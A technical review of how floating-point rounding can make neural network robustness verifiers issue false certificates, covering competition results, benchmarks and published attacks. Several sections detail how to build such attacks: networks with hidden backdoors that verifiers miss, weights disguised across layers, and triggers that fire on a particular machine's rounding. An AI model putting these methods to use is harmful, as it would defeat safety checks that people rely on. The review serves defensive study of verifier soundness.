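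| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | none stated |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance | none stated |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation | "unsat" answers rest on sampling |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | none stated |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | none stated |

These numbers also include "sat" answers with a missing or invalid counterexample, so they are not counts of false certificates. Agate accounts for most of the total and got no credit for any "sat" answer in the main part of the contest. Its developer attributes at least part of the problem to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for submission.

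SobolBox probably issued false certificates, but its sampling method is enough to explain them without rounding error. It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling inputs and searching around the most promising ones. If it misses the worst input, it can return "unsat" when a counterexample exists, even in exact arithmetic. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

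NeuralSAT and nnenum received most of their penalties on safeNLP, a set of small networks that classify sentences. Rounding could have caused these penalties in two ways. It might have made a bound slightly too high, leading to a false "unsat". Or the tool might have found a genuine violation but recorded an input slightly outside the permitted range, which this year's rules no longer allow. Only the first would be a false certificate. An ordinary bug could also explain the penalties.

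File formats are another possible source of errors. The older version of VNN-LIB, the language that describes the problems, had no precise syntax and no standard program for reading it, so each team wrote its own. These programs accepted slightly different syntax. A tool that misreads a "less than" sign can solve the wrong problem even if its computation is correct. The contest introduced a stricter version this year, but tools could still use the old one.

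The best tools made very few detectable errors. The top three, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, received credit for 5,515 "unsat" answers between them and had one penalty. This is good evidence against frequent, large mistakes, but much weaker evidence about rounding, because a counterexample that depends on rounding may occupy a tiny part of the permitted region, and the tools' attacks don't target such places.

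ACT, which finished tenth, answered "unsat" on all 200 instances of a vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark, by contrast, ACT proved only 35 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT received full marks on the transformer benchmark because nobody found a counterexample to any of its answers. It may have a better method for transformers, but its score would be the same if some of those answers were false and nobody had found the counterexamples.

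The benchmark's creators removed most instances with known adversarial examples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes their warning that the benchmark might therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

### Benchmarks with known answers

SoundnessBench addresses this problem by planting counterexamples in some of its instances and making them difficult for PGD and similar attacks to find. A tool therefore can't rely on an easy attack to catch them when its proof is wrong, and the organisers can use the known counterexamples to disprove a false "unsat". The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark for the competition, following earlier work by Zhou and colleagues.

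This year's version had 60 instances on two networks. α,β-CROWN proved 14, found counterexamples to 45, and received a penalty on the remaining one. NeuralSAT also proved 14, but it found only 13 counterexamples and received eight penalties. Vibecheck, PyRAT, CORA and two other tools received no penalties.

A false "unsat" on SoundnessBench would show that a verifier is wrong, but not why. The margin by which the planted counterexample violates the property would help identify the cause. If the margin is −0.1, float32 rounding is an unlikely cause and a bug is much more plausible. If it is −0.0000001, rounding becomes a good candidate. The competition results don't include these margins.

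Edoardo Manino generated 100 logical formulas for SAT ReLU, another test of correctness. Some assignment of true and false values makes the formula true in 50 of them. He then translated each formula into a small ReLU network whose inputs can take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

The network has two outputs. For inputs that are all 0 or 1, the first output, y₁, is at least 1 if the assignment makes the formula true. The second, y₂, is positive whenever some input is strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample needs y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so it must be a true solution of the formula.

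Since y₂ is positive at fractional inputs arbitrarily close to a solution, and a ReLU network's output is continuous, y₂ must be exactly 0 at the solution. A verifier that overestimates its lower bound on y₂ by even 10^-8 could wrongly determine that y₂ is always positive and return "unsat". For an ordinary image, the smallest margin within the radius would almost never be exactly zero. SAT ReLU is therefore a sensitive test for small errors, but it provides little evidence of how often they matter on ordinary inputs.

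### Tsao and Talbot's experiment

Most tools begin with an attack. If it finds a counterexample, they answer "sat" and never try to prove that none exists, so a faulty proof method can go unnoticed. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) switched the attacks off and otherwise left the tools mostly at their default settings. They selected nine SAT ReLU instances from last year's competition, three of each size, and gave each tool five minutes per instance.

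One study compared α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and Marabou with its own solver, JET. JET keeps every number inside an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up at every step, so the interval always contains the exact value. PyRAT can do the same on a CPU, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction.

Wrong answers appeared on two of the three small instances. Both have a solution, so the correct answer is "sat".

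| Tool | First small instance | Third small instance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | unsat | unsat |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | unsat | unknown |
| PyRAT, CPU, safe rounding | timeout | timeout |
| PyRAT, GPU | unsat | unsat |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | sat | sat |
| Marabou, CPU | sat | sat |
| JET, CPU and GPU | sat | sat |

Five runs therefore gave a false "unsat". The solutions exist in exact arithmetic, so the errors must come from the verifiers, not from rounding in the network. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT ran out of time on the six larger instances, so we can't tell from this experiment how they behave there.

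Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding. This is plausible, since the smallest error is enough to cause a wrong answer on SAT ReLU. α,β-CROWN also gives different answers on the two kinds of processor, which suggests that numerical details matter, because the same sum can come out slightly differently on each.

However, they did not isolate the cause. The natural comparison would be between PyRAT with and without safe rounding, but the safe version timed out on both instances, so it is unknown whether it would have made the same mistake. The two versions also ran on different hardware, so rounding was not the only difference between them. α,β-CROWN can calculate in either float32 or float64, but Tsao and Talbot do not report a comparison.

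Another possible explanation, which involves no rounding, is that a tool accepts a lower bound of exactly 0 when it should require one above 0. Because y₂ is exactly 0 at a solution, such a tool will answer "unsat" even with perfect arithmetic. This could be a bug, a default setting or a misunderstanding of the file format. It would hardly ever matter for ordinary images, whose bounds are almost never exactly 0.

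Their other evidence doesn't settle the question either. They gave Gurobi, the commercial solver that several verifiers use, six equations containing sines and cosines, and compared its solution with a guaranteed range from IBEX, an interval solver. Three of Gurobi's six values were outside the range, but only by about 1 to 3 × 10^-14. This confirms that Gurobi's answers are approximate, but not that an error of this size changed the verdict on any network. NeuralSAT also crashed on one of the large instances with an "Unknown MIP solver error", but that isn't evidence of a false certificate.

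With their usual attacks switched on, the tools did much better. Tsao and Talbot note that α,β-CROWN solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances correctly in last year's contest. It did so again this year, and PyRAT found counterexamples for all 50 formulas that have a solution. Someone using either tool in its competition setup would not have seen the false answers. Still, switching off the attacks is a fair test, because people need a certificate most when an attack has failed and they have only the proof to rely on.

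SuperSimple's results this year may be an example of the same problem in normal use. This deliberately basic tool runs PGD and, if that fails, computes bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN. Of the 50 formulas with a solution, it found counterexamples for 34, received penalties on 14 and left two unanswered. This would happen if PGD missed 16 solutions and the tool then used the bounds to wrongly certify that 14 of those formulas had no solution. But the published results show the penalties without the answers, so invalid counterexamples can't be ruled out as the cause.

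### How a study could isolate rounding

A convincing study would start with a certificate and a counterexample to it. Floating-point weights and inputs are exact fractions, so a researcher can calculate a ReLU network's margin at the counterexample without rounding. If the exact margin is positive but the network's computed margin is negative, rounding in the network caused the counterexample. If the exact margin is negative, the error is in the verifier, and the researcher has to find out whether rounding or something else caused it.

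Rerunning the verifier in float64 isn't quite enough to tell whether rounding caused a false certificate. A tiny numerical difference can make a branch-and-bound verifier split the problem in a different order, so it may avoid the mistake even if the cause was a bug. A better test would be to record every split and choice from the original run, then repeat the same steps in exact arithmetic. If the false bound disappears, rounding caused it; otherwise, the method or the code is wrong.

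The researcher should also vary the solver's tolerance separately from the number format. Solvers accept small constraint violations by design, so a loose tolerance can produce a false certificate even if every operation is accurate. On SAT ReLU, it would also be worth relaxing the condition on the second output from y₂ ≤ 0 to y₂ ≤ 0.001, so that each counterexample satisfies it with a small margin. A verifier that still returns "unsat" probably has a more serious problem than rounding or the treatment of exact zeros.

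ACT already has a simpler check for unsound bounds, which runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the results lie within the computed bounds. Violations of around 10^-6 that shrink in float64 would point to rounding, while a violation of 0.1 that stays the same would point to a bug.

To find out how common the problem is, researchers would then have to apply these tests to certificates not selected for being close to failure. They could run a complete verifier on ordinary test images at the usual radii, record the certified lower bound for each image, and search most intensively where the bound is smallest. Repeating the experiment in float16 would show whether false certificates become more common as rounding errors grow.

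Murray's work comes closest to this design. He tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that makes no rounding errors of its own, checked the counterexamples exactly, and varied the number format. But it is a Lipschitz certifier, and its conservatism protects many of its certificates. For complete verifiers, it would help if the competition organisers carried out their long-term plan to require a checkable proof with every "unsat" answer, because anyone could then repeat the proof in exact arithmetic and find any step that fails.

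## What if someone chooses the input or the radius?

Murray's search refuted none of roughly 22,000 certificates for ordinary test images at radii fixed in advance. But an attacker can look for certificates whose lower bound is almost zero, which rounding is most likely to make false. The attacker can adjust the input at a fixed radius, or keep an ordinary input and adjust the radius. Researchers have tried both without changing a trained network's weights.

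### Why borderline inputs always exist

Jia and Rinard prove that almost every network has inputs that a complete verifier should certify, but only by a very small margin. For a fixed radius and class t, the worst-case margin of an image x is the smallest exact margin of t over its strongest rival class anywhere within the radius of x. This worst-case margin is positive if the network robustly assigns x to t, and negative if the network assigns x to another class, since x lies within its own radius.

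If we gradually blend the first image into the second, the worst-case margin changes continuously, because a ReLU network is continuous, and it passes through every value in between. At some point it is positive but smaller than 0.000001, or any other positive number we choose. The image at that point is robust in exact arithmetic, so a complete verifier should certify it, with a certified lower bound barely above zero.

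The proof needs only one input that is robustly in class t and one that is not in class t. It does assume that pixels can take any real value. Float32 pixels can't, but neighbouring float32 numbers between 0 and 1 are at most 6 × 10^-8 apart, so an attacker can get very close to any real value in that range.

The same reasoning works for the radius. At radius zero, the worst-case margin is the margin at x. As the radius grows, the worst-case margin falls continuously, and it becomes negative once the region includes an input from another class. So every image has a radius at which a complete verifier should only just certify it.

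### Dimming an image until it barely passes

Jia and Rinard turned this into an attack on MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. The attack starts with a test image that MIPVerify certifies and multiplies every pixel by the same factor, between 1 (unchanged) and 0 (black). A binary search, which queries the verifier at every step, looks for two factors less than 10^-7 apart such that MIPVerify certifies the image at the larger factor but not at the smaller one. The image dimmed by the larger factor, called x, is at the edge of what the verifier certifies.

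The attack next looks for the point with the smallest margin within the radius of x. MIPVerify can check whether the margin stays above some number τ instead of above zero, and if the check fails, it returns an image as a counterexample. A second binary search finds two values of τ less than 10^-7 apart, where MIPVerify accepts the lower and rejects the higher. The counterexample for the higher value has nearly the smallest margin in the region.

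From here on, the attack uses the network as it actually runs. It adds random changes of up to 2 × 10^-7 per pixel to small patches of the worst image and keeps a change if it lowers the computed margin. These changes barely affect the exact margin, but a chance jump in the rounding error can push the computed margin below zero. The attack makes up to 1,000 passes over the image and keeps every pixel within the permitted range.

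Jia and Rinard trained small networks to be robust, each with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. MIPVerify certified 94.63% of MNIST images at an l∞ radius of 0.1 and 44.73% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. Because the verifier is slow, the experiment used only 32 certified images from each dataset. Each image was tested with five programs for computing the convolutions, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

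| Convolution program | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, ordinary processor | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch default, ordinary processor | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd, graphics processor | 7 | 25 |
| Total, of 160 | 16 | 66 |

The Winograd program, which trades some accuracy for speed, failed in half of its 64 cases, and the other four programs failed in about a fifth of theirs. All five programs used the same dimmed images and certificates. If the only problem were an inaccurate verifier that had missed a clearly negative margin, they should mostly have failed in the same cases, so rounding in the network must have determined the outcome in many cases.

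The overall success rate of 26% mostly reflects how close the search got to the boundary. The solver often became extremely slow near the boundary and ran out of time, which left some starting points far from it, in one case with a computed margin of 3.7. The attack worked in all 35 cases where the starting margin was below 8.3 × 10^-7, and in 18 of those the network already gave the wrong class before any random changes. It worked in only 47 of the other 285 cases, and the largest starting margin among those 47 was 3.2 × 10^-4. In that case, the verifier may have missed the true worst point, and the random changes may have found a worse one as well as a favourable rounding error.

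To use these images, an attacker would need unusual access that allows feeding floating-point numbers straight into the network, because multiplying pixels by an arbitrary factor takes them off the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary 8-bit image. Someone limited to 8-bit files would first have to find a borderline 8-bit image. On MNIST, the radius of 0.1 is also 25.5 brightness levels, but a pixel in an 8-bit image can change by at most 25, so the altered image's margin will usually stay a little above the minimum. CIFAR-10 doesn't have this second obstacle because its radius is exactly two levels.

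### Why CROWN refused the dimmed images

Jia and Rinard also tested the MNIST images with CROWN, an incomplete verifier that propagates linear bounds through the network. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the dimmed ones, whereas MIPVerify had certified every image in both sets.

The difference arises because CROWN's bounds are conservative. Suppose that the true worst-case margin of a dimmed image is 0.000001 and that CROWN's bound is too low by 0.2. The bound is then about −0.2, so CROWN doesn't certify the image. The attacker could instead dim an image until CROWN only just certifies it, but the true worst-case margin would still be about 0.2, far more than float32 rounding is likely to remove in a small network. Jia and Rinard didn't try this, so the comparison shows only that images at the limit of what MIPVerify certifies are well beyond the limit of what CROWN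 certifies. Because of the same conservatism, CROWN failed to certify three of the 32 ordinary images.

The protection also depends on the radius, because a verifier overestimates little when the input can hardly change. Murray's counterexamples to an incomplete verifier on ordinary networks all had tiny radii. Jia and Rinard got a false certificate from CROWN at a normal radius, but only with a network designed to fool the verifier.

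### Choosing the radius instead

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022, revised 2024), Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein left the test images unaltered and chose the radius. They consider this a stronger attack than Jia and Rinard's, whose certificates were for dimmed images. It is stronger in that the certified image is one a user might really have, but it also gives the attacker control of the radius.

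For neural networks, the attack starts at a test image x and finds which ReLUs are active. As long as those stay the same, the network is linear, so the direction in which a rival class's score catches up fastest is easy to compute. The attack moves the image by 0.00001 in that direction, recomputes the direction, and repeats until the class changes at some image x′. It then measures the l2 distance from x to x′ and uses the verifier to check whether x is robust at exactly that distance.

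The verifier should always refuse, since x′ is a counterexample. Jin and colleagues count every certificate as a success for the attack.

| Verifier | MNIST network | Accuracy | Adversarial examples found | Wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | one hidden neuron, positive weights, digits 0 and 1 only | 99.67% | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden neurons, normal training | 96.73% | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.83%) |
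| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden neurons, positive weights | 84.14% | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.76%) |

The networks with positive weights are artificial. Training kept all the weights and biases of their hidden layers at or above zero, and pixels are never negative, so every ReLU is active on every image and the whole network is a linear function. Of these figures, only the 15.83% comes from a normal network, and that network has just 100 hidden neurons.

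### Linear classifiers and the rounding of the distance

Linear classifiers are a useful test case because their largest certifiable radius has a simple formula. If the class depends on the sign of w·x + b, the distance from x to the boundary is

R = |w·x + b| ÷ ‖w‖.

In exact arithmetic, no change smaller than R can alter the class, and any larger radius contains an input with the other class, so R is the largest radius that can be certified.

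The attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed distance, then tries thousands of variations of that change. Each variation shifts every coordinate of the change by at most two floating-point numbers up or down. Ordinary attacks such as PGD don't search at such a fine scale. For one MNIST image with pixels from 0 to 255, the successful change had a computed length of 333.6087764918924, just below the certified radius of 333.6087764918925.

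Computing the l2 length of a change also involves rounding, which matters when two lengths agree to that many digits. The computed length can be too small, so Jin and colleagues use two threat models. In the weak model, an attack succeeds if the computed length is no greater than the certified radius. Some of these inputs may actually lie just outside the radius, and those don't show that the certificate is false. In the strong model, an attack succeeds only if an upper bound on the true length, computed with interval arithmetic, is within the radius.

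| Linear classifiers | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and inputs, as the number of dimensions grows towards 100 | levels off at about 50% | levels off at about 5% |
| MNIST digit pairs, highest rate for any of 45 classifiers | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| MNIST classifiers with at least one success | 44 of 45 | 11 of 45 |

Each MNIST classifier distinguishes two digits and was tested on about 2,000 images, so the strong model's highest rate, 0.16%, is three images. Across all 45 classifiers, the strong model has about 15 successes in roughly 90,000 attempts. It rejects any input whose upper limit on length exceeds the radius, even if the true length doesn't. The real rate of false certificates is somewhere between the two columns. Still, most of the weak model's successes on MNIST disappear once the attack has to prove that its input is inside the radius.

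The 50% for random classifiers arises because rounding is about as likely to raise the radius as to lower it, and whenever it raises the radius, a careful enough search can find an input in the gap between the true radius and the computed one. Jin and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing the computed radius with a much more accurate one.

The rate levels off at about 50% in both float32 and float64, although the unit roundoff is about 500 million times smaller in float64. So for a radius exactly on the boundary, the success rate depends on how often the rounding error is in the wrong direction, and almost not at all on how large it is. Verifiers with errors of 0.1 and 10^-15 could both fail half the time.

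### What could explain the neural network rates

All the neural network results use the weak model. The attack's final step takes x′ past the boundary by at most 0.00001, so an error of about that size in the distance could matter. For a typical sum of 784 squares in float32, the relative error is up to about 1.7 × 10^-6, and taking the square root halves it. If x′ is 3 away from x, the computed distance could then be off by about 0.0000025, a quarter of a step. In some cases that would be enough to bring the radius back inside the boundary, making the certificate true. In float64, the error would be negligible.

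Jia and Rinard's results don't have this weakness because they measured changes in the l∞ norm. Computing it takes one subtraction per pixel and then selects the largest absolute difference, so errors can't accumulate. Jia and Rinard also checked the limits in both float32 and float64. An l2 attack could avoid the problem too, by summing the squared changes in exact arithmetic and comparing the total with the squared radius.

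The solver is another possible cause. The mixed-integer method uses Gurobi, which by default accepts constraint violations of up to 10^-6 and integer variables within 10^-5 of a whole number, according to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. These tolerances are absolute, so they don't shrink when the numbers in the problem are small.

Many of these inaccuracies make the verifier more cautious. A ReLU's output y must satisfy y ≤ u·a, where u is the largest value its input can take and a is 0 or 1. If u is 10 and the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, then y can be as large as 0.0001 when it should be 0. This gives the solver extra solutions to choose from, so the minimum margin it finds may be too low, and it may reject a robust input.

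A false certificate requires an error in the other direction. The optimality tolerance, also 10^-6, could cause such an error because it lets the solver stop when a slight improvement is still possible. The minimum it reports can then be slightly too high. In *Does the Gurobi MIP Solver use safe bounds?*, a question on the company's support forum, Renan describes this effect and asks whether it could make the solver wrongly discard part of a problem. Gurobi replied more than three years ago that it tries to be as accurate as possible but "cannot guarantee 100% correctness" on numerically difficult problems.

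The verifier can also make a mistake before it calls the solver. It first computes a range for each neuron, and if rounding makes a range slightly too narrow, the problem it gives the solver may exclude the true worst point. Jia and Rinard point out that even an exact solver wouldn't help unless the ranges were also computed exactly.

Jin and colleagues' success rates reflect how near the attack got to the boundary, but they don't separate these causes. The artificial network with 100 neurons is linear, so the attack heads straight for the boundary and the radius is usually at most 0.00001 too large. In the normal network, the best direction changes along the way, so the path may not be the shortest and the radius can exceed the true distance by much more. That makes it easier for the verifier to correctly refuse to certify the radius. This could explain much of the difference between 60.76%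 and 15.83%, even if the numerical errors were the same size in both networks.

β-CROWN was wrong in only 2.6% of cases, although the attack on its network also headed straight for the boundary. That would fit with the solver being a major source of error in the mixed-integer results. But a network with one hidden neuron also does far less arithmetic than one with 100, so the comparison isn't clean.

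Jin and colleagues report a rate of up to 21.11% for randomized smoothing, a method that classifies an input by a vote over many noisy copies of it, but rounding is probably not the main cause. The rate fell from 21.11% with 100 noisy copies to 4.79% with 10,000 at the same noise level, and there is no obvious reason why more copies should reduce rounding error. A vote over 100 random copies can easily change from one run to the next, and the attack tried 1,000 slightly different images for each certificate, which gave it many opportunities to find a vote that came out wrong by chance. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how the attack interacts with the method's built-in chance of failure. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2023) gives firmer evidence that rounding can break smoothing, with an example of a certified radius of 1.26 around a point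 that has an adversarial example only 0.8 away.

### How often a normal radius lands on the boundary

Jin and colleagues chose a new radius for every image, always slightly larger than the distance to a known adversarial example. A user normally fixes one radius for a whole dataset, so none of these rates is the probability that a certificate in ordinary use is false.

Suppose the distances from MNIST images to the nearest boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 2. A fixed radius of 0.3 would exceed the distance by less than 0.00001 for one image in 200,000. If the verifier wrongly certified 15.83% of those, it would issue one false certificate per 1.3 million images. An experiment on the 10,000 MNIST test images would be unlikely to find one.

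This estimate could be much too low, because it assumes that the verifier makes errors only within 0.00001 of the boundary. Jin and colleagues didn't test how far past the boundary the radius must be before the verifier reliably rejects it. If that distance were 0.001, one image in 2,000 would be at risk. An easy way to measure it would be to increase the radius in small steps after each success and record where the false certificates stop.

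Sometimes, though, a radius on the boundary is normal. The formula for linear classifiers always gives the largest radius it can, and anyone who uses a complete verifier to find the largest certifiable radius for each image gets a certificate with almost no slack. False certificates could then be common even without an attacker. Most would probably be wrong by very little, like the MNIST radius that was too large in the thirteenth decimal place. An error that small makes no difference to someone deciding whether a classifier can tolerate a certain amount of noise.

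### Does a guarantee have to survive every query?

Jin and colleagues respond to complaints about unusual radii by saying that the success rate should be zero. A certificate is meant to rule out any adversarial example within the radius, however the radius was chosen. Jia and Rinard similarly write that a verifier that ignores floating-point error provides no safety guarantee against malicious inputs.

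They are right about what a certificate means. A proof is preferable to a large number of tests because it also covers inputs nobody thought to test, including those an attacker picks. If a verifier is right on 22,000 ordinary images but wrong on a dimmed one, it has passed a good test, but its certificates are not proofs. One counterexample is enough to show this, so the argument holds whether the rate is 2.6% or 60.76%.

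It is less clear how much an attacker would gain. Suppose a system certifies each incoming image and rejects any it can't certify. The attacker dims an image until it barely passes, then finds a nearby image that the network misclassifies. The dimmed image's certificate is false, but the network still classifies that image correctly. The misclassified image is practically on the boundary between two classes, so the verifier will almost certainly refuse to certify it and the system will reject it.

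The attacker does better if the system certifies an image once and then trusts anything close to it. A face recognition system might certify a reference photograph when a user enrols and later assume that every photograph within the radius gets the same answer. An attacker who could supply the reference photograph as raw floating-point numbers could prepare both it and the later photograph in advance. Jin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no certified classifier in deployment, so for now both of these systems are hypothetical.

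## What if someone chooses the weights or the machine?

An attacker who can choose only the input or the radius has to look for certified lower bounds close to zero. Someone who supplies the network can instead make the rounding errors so large that even certificates with bounds well above zero are false. Researchers have built such networks in four ways.

### A switch that the verifier misses

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) starts from the sum ω − ω + 1, where ω is larger than 2^53. In float64 the result is 1 if the computer adds the 1 last, but 0 if it adds the 1 to ω first, because the 1 is lost in rounding.

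Their simplest network takes a single number x between 0 and 1. A neuron B outputs 1 when x is at most 0.5 and less than 1 when x is larger. The next neuron computes

C = ReLU(ω·B − ω + 1).

For x up to 0.5, this is ω − ω + 1, so C is 1. Above 0.5, ω magnifies the small drop in B into a huge negative number, so the ReLU outputs 0. The value of C determines the class. A verifier that adds the 1 too early computes C as 0 everywhere and reports that the class never changes.

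Zombori and colleagues gave this network to the complete verifier MIPVerify and asked it about a region that covered every permitted x. They tried 500 slopes for B and 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70, with three solvers. All three gave the wrong answer every time. The only harmful rounding is in the verifier. The network itself adds the 1 last and computes C correctly, so these certificates are false even in exact arithmetic.

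The same switch can control a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the input. Zombori and colleagues added one to the MNIST network for which Tjeng and colleagues had found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images. The switch turns on when the top left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image, rises above 0.05. The enlarged network keeps two copies of the ten scores, one of them shifted by one place, and the switch controls which copy is suppressed. When it is on, the network classifies an image as a 4 if it previously classified it as a 3.

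A perturbation within an l∞ radius of 0.1 can turn the switch on from any test image, so every image that the network classifies correctly has an adversarial example. MIPVerify still reported an adversarial error of 4.38%, the same as for the original network. More than 95% of the test images therefore received false certificates at the usual radius.

A weight of 10^17 is easy to notice, but an attacker can replace it with a product of smaller weights in successive layers. Over 50 layers, an average weight of about 2.1 is enough to reach 2^54. Networks disguised this way fooled all three solvers in 92% to 99% of cases when ω was 2^54, and in every case when ω was larger.

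Ordinary attacks were better than the verifier at finding the first version of the backdoor. PGD succeeded on more than 30% of the images, and another attack on more than 90%. Zombori and colleagues then changed the trigger to a pattern of lighter and darker pixels in a 3 × 3 corner. After that change, both attacks succeeded on less than 3% of the images, the same as for the network without a backdoor.

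They also ran quick tests on four other verifiers, without tuning them.

| Verifier | Simple network | MNIST network with backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | correct | could not process it |
| Neurify | false certificate at radii above about 0.85 | 1,000 false certificates for 1,000 images |
| nnenum | false certificate after a small change to the network | 180 false certificates for 980 images, the rest undecided |
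| RefinePoly | not tested | 33 false certificates for 980 images, the rest undecided |

Neurify's bounds included infinite and undefined values, so a programming error may explain its result. RefinePoly combines a mixed-integer solver with DeepPoly, which is meant to be sound for floating-point execution, and the test doesn't show whether the solver or DeepPoly failed. RefinePoly had certified 928 of the 980 images on the original network. With the backdoor added, it certified far fewer but still issued false certificates.

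### Adding noise to the weights

As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by a tiny relative amount before verifying the network. With changes of up to one part in a billion, the two copies of ω no longer cancel. If ω is 2^54, they differ by about ten million, and adding 1 to that makes no practical difference.

Half the time the difference is negative, so C is always 0 and the backdoor no longer works. Otherwise C becomes a large positive number whenever the switch is on, which the verifier can detect. On backdoored networks where the switch still worked, MIPVerify found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. With noise of one part in a thousand, the rate was 75.85%. A user can repeat the test with fresh noise, or deploy the noisy network itself so that the certificate applies to the weights in use.

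Adding the noise didn't change the original network's accuracy or its verification results. But Zombori and colleagues offer it only as a defense against their own attack, and they expect that other attacks are possible. For example, the noise would not repair the network that Murray later built, because that network's rounding errors come from large values inside it and remain after a small change to the weights. Float32 couldn't store most changes of one part in a billion, because its unit roundoff is about 60 times larger.

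### Exploiting merged layers

Conservatism usually protects CROWN from small rounding errors, so Jia and Rinard designed a network on which its bound has almost none.

They exploit a common shortcut. If a verifier can prove that a ReLU is active throughout the region, the ReLU has no effect there, and the layers on either side of it form a single linear function. The verifier then saves time by multiplying their weight matrices into one. The merged layer is equivalent to the original layers in exact arithmetic but not in floating point, because the deployed network still computes the layers one after another and rounds at each step.

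The network takes a 13 × 13 image and has a convolutional layer, two layers of 16 neurons and a final hidden neuron u. Its weights are random, but Jia and Rinard chose the biases so that every ReLU before u is always active. They set the bias of u so that the largest possible input to u within the radius is exactly 0. In exact arithmetic, u therefore always outputs 0. The two class scores are u and the constant 10^-7, so the second class wins by 10^-7.

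CROWN proves this and issues a certificate. Jia and Rinard then moved the image to the corner of the permitted region where the input of u should be 0, and made tiny random changes until rounding pushed u above 10^-7. This worked with all five programs they tried for computing convolutions.

An attacker can disguise a suspiciously small margin of 10^-7 by multiplying both scores by 10^7, which raises the margin to 1 and enlarges the rounding error by the same factor. The attacker can also spread the multiplication over several layers, each with a factor of 10. A user who looked only at the final scores would see nothing unusual.

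### A bias of a million

Both networks depend on how a verifier does its own arithmetic. Murray asked whether altered weights could also defeat Tobler and colleagues' exact certifier. His search on the unmodified networks had not disproved its certificates for ordinary test images.

He added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and gave the output layer a bias that cancels the effect. In exact arithmetic the scores hardly change. The small change occurs because the large bias keeps every ReLU in that layer active. Biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier subtracts the same L·ε as before.

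In float32, the change makes rounding errors much larger. Numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so each neuron in the layer loses any finer detail when the network adds the bias. The output layer then adds up products of these huge values, which introduces more large rounding errors. Subtracting the large constant at the end returns the scores to their normal size but does not remove the errors. Murray estimates that this makes the deviation about a million times larger.

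The network still classifies 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier issues 9,549 certificates at a radius of 0.3, and Murray's search refuted 24 of them. He did the same with the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

| Network | Added bias | Float32 spacing near that value | Radius | Certificates refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
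| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 1/16 | 0.3 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3,000,000 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 1/4 | 0.141 | 370 (7.9%) |

Of the results on false certificates so far, these are the closest to normal use, because only the weights are unusual. Each certificate is for an unaltered test image at a standard radius, and the image that refutes it is also an ordinary 8-bit image. There are probably more false certificates than PGD found, since it finds large rounding errors only by luck.

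It is a crude attack, though. The rounding errors are more or less random, so the attacker can't choose which images will fail or what class they will get, as they could with Zombori and colleagues' backdoor. Anyone who printed the biases would also notice them at once, since the original networks have none and Murray doesn't try to disguise them. He only wanted to confirm that the exact certifier doesn't account for the network's rounding. His own certifier, which does, issues no certificates for the three altered networks at these radii.

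### When the machine is the trigger

Szász and colleagues built backdoors triggered by the computer running the network rather than by the input image. The network behaves normally on the machine used to verify it but misbehaves on the machine where it is deployed.

A network that changes its behaviour depending on the machine needs a detector, a neuron whose output depends on how the computer rounds. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, detects precision with (2^24 + 1) − 2^24, which is 1 in float64 and 0 in float32. The addition has to happen before the subtraction. A network can guarantee this order by computing 2^24 + 1 in one layer and subtracting 2^24 in the next, which can't start until the first has finished. The result can work like Zombori and colleagues' switch, selecting between normal and malicious behaviour.

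Detecting the order of additions works in a similar way. Szász uses the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1 in float64. Neighbouring float64 numbers just above 2^53 are 2 apart, so adding the 1s to 2^53 one at a time leaves it unchanged, while adding them together first gives 2^53 + 2.

| Order | Float64 result | Interval bounds computed in this order |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
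| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

Subtracting 2^53 in the next layer leaves either 0 or 2, which could distinguish an ordinary processor from a graphics processor that adds in a different order.

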